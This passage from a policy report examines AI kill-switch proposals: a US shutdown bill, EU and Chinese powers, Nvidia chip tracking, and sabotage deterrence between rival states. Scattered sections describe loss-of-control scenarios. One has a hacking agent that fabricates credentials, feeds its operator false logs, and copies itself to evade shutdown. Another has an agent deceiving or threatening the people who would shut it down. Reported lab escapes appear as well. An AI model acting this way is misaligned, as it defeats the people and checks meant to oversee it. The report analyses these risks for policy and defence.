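One of the bill's examples of a loss of control is an AI system behaving contrary to its operator's instructions in a high-stakes setting. A commercial AI agent managing a hospital's operating schedule would fit that example if it ignored an instruction not to move a patient, even if nobody was harmed. Agents make mistakes like this often enough that a Secretary looking for a covered incident could probably find one at any large developer.

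The proportionality requirement should prevent a nationwide shutdown over one moved patient, and a court could enforce it. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies a reason to worry. One federal judge found that officials had used a security law to punish the company for criticising them. The D.C. Circuit, which would review orders under H.R. 9917, read a similar law broadly in the government's favour. The bill is still better than the June order, for which the Commerce Department did not have to report to Congress or identify any incident.

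CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that a mandatory switch would itself endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, with spare keys for the government. Critics feared that someone would steal or misuse the keys, and the project failed. The comparison is only partly fair, since H.R. 9917 gives officials no key, and companies can already turn off the models they host. But the bill would make every large developer keep a fast, dependable way to stop everything at once, and an attacker who seized it could disrupt all of that developer's customers.

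Supporters think the switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As they describe it, the poll was about whether developers should have the capability, which is easier to support than letting a cabinet secretary order its use.

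### Other American proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list two more federal proposals for kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey. They note that only some of the current proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while the others leave that decision to the company.

Senate negotiators have also considered acting earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. Unlike H.R. 9917, such a power could have addressed the concern about Fable 5. A more cautious House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), focuses on independent evaluation and reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties on the same day as H.R. 9917.

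The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which matters most in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch. That bill would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train.

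CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order asks experts to consider a kill switch, along with independent audits, but does not itself create a switch. The order puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of the work, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Newsom named the experts five days later, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Jordan Mills's *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (2026) reports that agencies had until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms and ways to place independent verifiers inside AI companies. The verifiers would address a weakness in California's existing safety law, which relies heavily on what developers say about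 themselves.

### Powers already in force in Europe and China

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a discussion with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. This process suits a model with a persistent flaw better than an emergency that needs an immediate response, such as an AI agent attacking hospitals.

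China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, deal mostly with content. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. In serious cases, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have Chinese companies block it. Regulators can use these powers to cut Chinese users off from a service quickly, but the powers were not designed for a model that its developer has lost control of.

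Like H.R. 9917, the European and Chinese rules leave a gap before a model's public release. The Chinese measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market but covers testing in real-world conditions, so whether it applies to a model that escapes from a laboratory test could depend on whether the escape makes the test a real-world one. Legislators assumed that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it, but the incidents that alarmed them in the summer of 2026 happened during testing.

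### Britain's refusal

The British government refused in September to create a last-resort shutdown power, arguing that people abroad could go on developing or misusing a model that Britain had blocked. No British law can stop a model in Virginia, but a national power can still be useful within Britain. Recalling contaminated food makes British shoppers safer even if the foreign factory keeps producing it. Similarly, a minister could order a British data centre to halt an agent, or tell hospitals and power companies to disconnect from a compromised service. The government's argument is more convincing for a model that attacks Britain from abroad, since disconnecting its British customers would not stop the attack.

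Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could probably use the act to keep a dangerous AI service out of British hospitals, but they would be drafting the rules during the emergency, and nobody would have practised carrying them out.

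### Why cutting the electricity may not work

President Trump has said of AI systems that "we always have something to stop them", which Axios took as a hint at kill switches. Colgan and colleagues explain in their Brown University study how cutting off the power, the last resort people usually have in mind, could fail.

The study considers a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, so the harder case is a lesser emergency in which they still have to obey the law. In the study's example, a hacking agent that a mid-sized firm adapted from a licensed model spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows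 nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may be unable to find the agent's machines, and backup generators may keep them running. The remaining problems are legal and institutional, including doubts about who may give such an order and who would carry it out. If the company won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They also warn that some agents may be able to copy themselves to other machines faster than anyone can issue an order, in which case cutting the power would achieve little.

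An AI agent that resisted being turned off could deceive or threaten the people who would order the shutdown, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out. Several safeguards might fail together because the agent would be trying to defeat them.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. For instance, the firm they describe would probably earn too little to fall under H.R. 9917. The developer of the original model might fall under the bill, but it has no control over the adapted agent, so it could not carry out an order from the Secretary to shut the agent down.

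### A British hospital with an American supplier

Suppose a British hospital uses a model that an American developer runs in two data centres, one in Virginia and one in Ireland. The hospital's requests normally go to Ireland, but the developer can send them to Virginia if the Irish site fails. Each of the three governments could stop a different part of this service.

| Authority | What it could stop | Who would lose the service |
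| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The model at both sites, through an order to the developer | Every customer, or only foreigners if Washington used export controls |
| European Commission | Sales of the model in the EU | EU customers, but probably not the British hospital |
| Ireland | The machines in the Irish data centre, with a suitable court order | Possibly nobody, if Virginia has room for the extra work |
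| Britain | Use of the model in Britain | British customers only |

The American government has by far the longest reach, because the developer controls the software in both Virginia and Ireland and must obey American law. If Washington ordered only the Virginia site to close, the hospital might not notice. The European Commission's power depends on where a company sells its model, so the Irish machines could probably keep serving a British customer after the Commission barred the model from the EU. If an Irish court stopped the machines, the hospital's work could move to Virginia, unless its contract forbids sending patient records to the United States.

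Each of these governments could interrupt at least part of the service, but Britain cannot make the developer continue it. Two orders to stop therefore do not conflict. If Washington and London both block the model, the hospital gets it back only when both lift their orders, even if they acted for different reasons and one of those reasons no longer applies.

A shutdown order could conflict with another country's law. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security orders a shutdown and a British court tells the developer to honour its contract with the hospital. The developer's executives and most of its property are in the United States, where defiance could cost $20 million a day, so it would probably obey the American order and pay the hospital damages. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. If the EU extended that approach to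 AI, an Irish data-centre operator could be unable to obey both American and EU law, though the developer might still be able to disable the model remotely.

Orders less drastic than a shutdown can also conflict. The US government might tell the developer to return to an earlier version of the model that the European Commission had made it withdraw over a different flaw. The developer could then satisfy both only by no longer serving the EU. H.R. 9917 would also require the developer to preserve its records of what the system did, some of which could contain details of British patients that data-protection law requires it to delete.

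The bill has no procedure for resolving such conflicts. Congress could at least require the department to notify allied governments when it gives an order. The British government would still have no say in the decision, but its officials could warn hospitals before the service stopped and tell U.S. officials which patients depended on it.

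## AI chips sold to China and the fear of remote shutdown

The American government cannot enforce a shutdown order on a model that a Chinese company runs in its own data centre. But many Chinese data centres use chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese officials began asking whether those chips contained a hidden off-switch. Nobody has published evidence of one, but the suspicion gave the Chinese government a reason, or at least an excuse, to reject chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

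### From a smuggling bill to a summons

Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rule, often through South-East Asia. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act to catch them. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation. The original House text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in exported chips. The department would also have had to study stronger measures. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that these included checking what a chip was computing, slowing it down and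 installing a kill switch.

In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market to stay within American limits. The administration had blocked the sales in April. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It gave no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

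Nvidia responded on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The words "should not" were meant for Washington, where Nvidia was trying to stop Congress from requiring the features that Beijing suspected the company had already installed.

Beijing either doubted these assurances or did not want to accept them. That August, the press reported that officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to pause work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

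### Approved chips waiting in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump offered China a better chip, the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case in January. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

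*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, this time because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping. She did not say why or for how long.

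It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear of a switch. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former White House official who wants tighter export controls, suggests other motives that don't require a belief in hidden switches. Feith thinks some in Beijing may want to force Chinese developers to use chips from Huawei, the main domestic supplier. Others may be waiting for Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation, or may already be getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

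Chinese buyers don't seem very frightened of a remote shutdown. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. Companies would hardly risk buying smuggled chips that they expected Washington to turn off. A ministry or an army has more reason to worry than an internet company, though, which would help explain the ban for state-funded data centres. The security fear is probably sincere in parts of the Chinese state, but it also helps justify an industrial policy that Beijing was already pursuing.

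The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. A House committee backed it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and in June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December.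 Bloomberg reported that all three were in it and that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification relies on timing. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is fresh and not a recording. The server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the time sets a limit on the distance:

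maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China. A reply from Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals travel more slowly through fibre than light does in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so a chip often appears further away than it is even when nobody has tampered with it. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, and so cannot make a distant chip appear nearby.

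The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, puts the precision of location verification at about 50 miles and says a software update could add the feature. At light speed, a signal covers 50 miles and back in about half a millisecond, so that precision requires a nearby server or very good knowledge of the local network. It would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to distinguish a warehouse in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border.

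The method can also fail if someone copies a chip's key and answers from another machine, or unplugs the chip from the network. A chip's failure to respond proves little by itself, since chips break and some secure data centres have no outside connection. Someone then has to inspect the site in person, which is partly why the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed on-site audits as an alternative.

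Disabling a chip remotely requires code on the chip that stops it working when a command arrives or a licence expires. A location check does not stop the chip. If chips sold to a Malaysian company turn up in Shenzhen, the check may alert Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The chips will keep running, though the Justice Department can prosecute the seller and the Commerce Department can refuse the buyer further export licences.

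Location tracking and remote shutdown both use a secret key, trusted firmware (the chip's built-in software) and regular contact with an outside server. A rule that stops the chip whenever its location check fails would create a geofence, which is an automatic off-switch. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to treat tracking as a step towards shutdown, although someone would still have to add that rule.

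In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. Use on this scale removes most of the reason to doubt that tracking is feasible.

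### What the bill would allow

The version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) provides that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Secretary would have no duty to require a kill switch, but the clause does not rule out the Secretary choosing to require one. The wording is therefore weaker than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

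Opponents point to the bill's second stage. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary would have to assess whether exported chips need stronger mechanisms. The assessment would cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate to prevent unauthorised use, and the Secretary could then make "additional mechanisms" a condition of export. A Secretary might try to use this power to require a kill switch. A court would have good grounds to object, because the bill's own examples of security mechanisms are all ways to locate a chip, and because the clause on kill switches suggests that Congress did not want them. Changing "direct" to "direct or permit" in that clause would remove the ambiguity.

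The drafting history favours the bill's supporters. The 2025 bill listed a kill switch among the measures to study, while the June 2026 version mentions one only in the clause meant to reassure people. The later version also accepts audits, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, instead of location signals. The claim that the bill is moving towards kill switches is therefore wrong, though opponents are right that it still allows one.

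Supporters' assurances about privacy also go further than the text. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the June version lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information. None of these requirements would apply to chips inside the United States, so only owners abroad would be monitored in this way.

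### Nvidia's security argument

Nvidia objects to openly required switches as well as secret ones. It argues that any way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since a single flaw could expose every chip that has it. Its chips run in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in data centres. Nvidia compares building in a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cites the failure of the Clipper Chip in the 1990s.

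The argument works well against remote shutdown. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, anyone who steals the signing key can shut down data centres across the world, while a smuggler can escape the switch by cutting the network cable. If chips instead stop when a regular licence fails to arrive, cutting the cable no longer helps the smuggler, but an attacker could shut the chips down without the key by knocking out the licence server. Designers could let chips run for a week without a licence to give operators time to react, but a smuggler would get the same week. Splitting the key among several holders makes theft harder ("Chips that need several parties' permission" explains how), but does not protect the server.

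The argument is much weaker against location verification. An attacker who took over a landmark server could produce false reports about where chips are, but could not turn the chips off. Theft of the location records is the more realistic danger, since a list of where the world's AI chips are would interest spies and military planners.

Supporters of location checks reply that the Clipper Chip was dangerous because it was secret. The government classified the chip's encryption algorithm, so most outside experts could not examine it. Even so, a researcher at AT&T found a way to evade the government's access in 1994. The Action Fund describes location checks as transparent software that the chip's owner controls. Banks protect payments with published algorithms that anyone may try to break, and keep only the keys secret. Nvidia could similarly publish the code for a location check and let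 buyers verify that their chips run that code and that it cannot interrupt a computation.

This is a good answer to the worry about hidden flaws. It is a weaker answer to the worry about control, because a buyer who must run the software as a condition of purchase has only limited control over it. It also does nothing for a buyer who distrusts whoever holds the switch. A Chinese ministry that audited an American kill switch would learn exactly how Washington could shut down its data centres, but this would not make the switch more acceptable to the ministry.

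Openness might have helped Nvidia more in the H20 dispute, where it had to prove that its chips had no hidden off-switch. A chip of the H20's generation has tens of billions of transistors, and much of its firmware is secret. Ordinary tests would miss a function that waits for a secret signal, and the Pentagon raised the same problem about Claude. The chips also accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a later update could add a switch that isn't there today. A Chinese operator could refuse the update, but would then go without security fixes.

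### How much China needs American chips

Most of the figures comparing American and Chinese chips come from supporters of export controls, and a wide gap helps them argue that the controls are working. Feith told the senators in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Those numbers come from a Council on Foreign Relations article arguing that the controls should stay. For output, Feith relied on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has opposed selling China better chips. It estimated that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2% as much.

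Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in keeping the Chinese market. Huang has argued for years against giving it up, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that doing so would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The gap is clearly large, though its exact size is uncertain. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back, and the smuggling is hard to explain otherwise. Comparing single chips exaggerates China's weakness somewhat, because Huawei links hundreds of its chips into one system to make up for their lower performance. This uses a lot of electricity, which China has, but it can't make up for producing so few chips.

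### Leverage that wears out

These estimates suggest that Washington has considerable leverage over Chinese AI, but only while China needs the chips. Each refusal or threat gives Beijing another reason to pay for a replacement. Chinese companies might have preferred Nvidia's chips and software indefinitely if they had been sure of the supply. Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while its own companies complained of shortages, accepting slower AI development so that China would eventually depend less on American chips.

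Feith denies that export controls drive China's effort to replace American chips. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and its push for self-reliance began before the chip restrictions. Feith thinks selling more chips would only subsidise that push. This is convincing about Beijing's aims, but it doesn't show that American threats have no effect on the pace. Feith makes a better point about China's ability to replace American chips. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and Chinese factories cannot make frontier chips in large numbers without them. American leverage may therefore last for years, even if using it makes Beijing more determined.

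A switch inside the chips would weaken this leverage faster. A buyer keeps the chips it already has when Washington refuses to sell more, but a built-in switch would put every chip it had bought at risk, so its safest course would be not to buy. Beijing turned away the H20 because it suspected a switch, and would be very unlikely to accept chips it knew had one. Those chips would then go mostly to American allies, and to whoever smuggled them out of allied countries. Washington would have the most leverage over the governments it least wants to threaten. Some of them already fear being cut off, as Europe's reaction to the June order showed.

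China can also threaten the United States. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, as Feith recounts with regret.

### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but not to serve foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until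 the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft is almost the opposite of the American order of June, which cut off foreigners using models online. Beijing would control the export of model weights but would not restrict online access, perhaps because it can still order a Chinese host to cut off a customer.

Open-weight models are the hardest case and matter most abroad, because many foreign users treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against an American cutoff. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Those exports would still need a license, so Beijing could hold back future models, though it cannot recall those that people have already downloaded.

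## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, and China can refuse to buy them, but neither government can order the other to stop training a model. A government that wanted that power would have to take it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that the great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and argue that the threat could prevent a race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

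### Why a threat might prevent a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that alone had it could develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. The paper compares this advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. If the government lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or fail. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia, for example.

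They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Each generation would design the next at machine speed, so a country a few months ahead could leave its rivals far behind.

The authors expect rivals to respond in steps, starting with espionage to find out what the project is doing. Covert sabotage might follow, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side time to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think a capable state could already do much of this. They say most AI companies have poor security, the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

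A leader who expected all this would see little point in racing to build superintelligence, because rivals would wreck the project before it was finished. In effect, each capable government would hold an off-switch over the others' projects and could use it without anyone's consent.

The authors deny advocating attacks. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy review of the debate, Delaney distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they make the standoff more stable. The authors do both. They want governments to discuss what would provoke them, settle the steps of escalation, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a dash to get ahead. Their denial is fair, but the plan still needs governments that are able and willing to attack.

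### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Both could survive a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither had a reason to strike first. Under MAIM, a government threatens to respond to a rival's research programme, and it has to strike first to carry out the threat.

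Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that this makes it less demanding than nuclear deterrence, because it doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. A government may give up on a project that keeps failing even if it doesn't know who is causing the failures. However, the early steps are also meant as a warning, which a government can't heed if it mistakes the sabotage for an accident or blames the wrong country.

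The penalties also differ greatly. Nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while successful sabotage may destroy only its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, another RAND commentary, point out that a government that voluntarily gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project rivals destroy. A government therefore has little to lose by going ahead.

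Suppose, for illustration, that a government valued sole control of superintelligence at $20 trillion and an attempt cost $1 trillion. The attempt would be worth its cost on average if it had more than a one-in-twenty chance of getting past the saboteurs. To deter such a government, its rivals would have to make success almost impossible or threaten much more than the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that they would probably have to threaten wider attacks, with a much higher risk of war. Abecassis acknowledges that cautious leaders might still decline a gamble that looked favourable on average.

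### Is the fear justified?

MAIM assumes that a government believes a rival's superintelligence would leave it helpless. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into a decisive one.

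Even then, nuclear weapons might protect the weaker side. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or shoot down every missile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's argument but warn that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

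It isn't clear that Beijing has this fear. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security finds in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that Beijing is giving higher priority to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level. But China's AI community is not organised around that goal as Silicon Valley is. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. If so, the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain an American dash for AGI may not exist yet.

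### Seeing inside a rival's project

Governments can find each other's data centres fairly easily. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on them in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), and construction on that scale is hard to hide. But governments can learn little from the buildings about the models inside. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. This difficulty is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

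OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 support Arnold's argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a partisan account by campaigners against superintelligence, dates the first escapes of AI agents inside the company to May. OpenAI did not publicly admit its part in the Hugging Face break-in until late July, and outsiders learned in August that the situation was worse than the first announcement had implied.

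A foreign intelligence service could have known sooner. OpenAI's models found stored credentials in its systems, so a skilled intruder might have done the same. That fits Hendrycks and Khoja's low opinion of the companies' security. But OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the break-in and still failed to prevent it, and a spy reading the company's files could easily have misjudged the danger too.

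The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence could begin with ordinary espionage, and that governments could gain better access as it matured. That could work, but governments would have the poorest information in the early years, when they had the least experience of reading each other's signals.

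### Too fast or too gradual

A government also has to recognise when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at recursion, where AI systems design their own successors without people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were doing this.

Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Mazarr expects many small steps, with uneven progress across fields, so there would be no obvious moment to strike. Either would be a problem for MAIM, which works best if the change takes months or years. Delaney thinks this is likely, as do Hendrycks and Khoja.

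Even at that speed, a government could advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack. AI already helps with AI research, and human researchers might hand over their remaining work gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. The US government has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because a blackout is obvious, while officials could argue for months about whether an AI project had become fully autonomous.

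By late 2026 Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI was a matter of public dispute, but China has not publicly threatened to sabotage the company. It may not consider current work dangerous enough, or it may be acting covertly, but the red line has had little visible effect so far.

### Damage and delay

Sabotage also has to do lasting harm. MIRI's essay observes that a developer whose training run is corrupted can restore an earlier copy, and that an attack spread across different kinds of machines would probably miss many of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is thought to have affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but continued. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites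 in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. A government determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its project, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than the original prediction that no power would dare attempt a dash.

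On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said Iran targeted one of them, in Bahrain, because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The attack showed that data centres are vulnerable even to a much weaker military power. But it was not an attempt to stop a frontier project, and a site in Bahrain is much easier to hit than one in Virginia.

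Because of the building boom, an attacker would have to hit more sites to stop development. But some of the new sites are being built in the Gulf, where American forces would find them harder to protect and an attack would draw in the host country. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave AI projects poorly protected. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who could still see into a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks would be less likely to use missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the missile threat would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet weak security also makes model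 weights easier to steal, and OpenAI's models escaped through flaws in its own network. If a company fixed those flaws to contain its AI, Beijing could think it was preparing to race ahead.

### Retaliation

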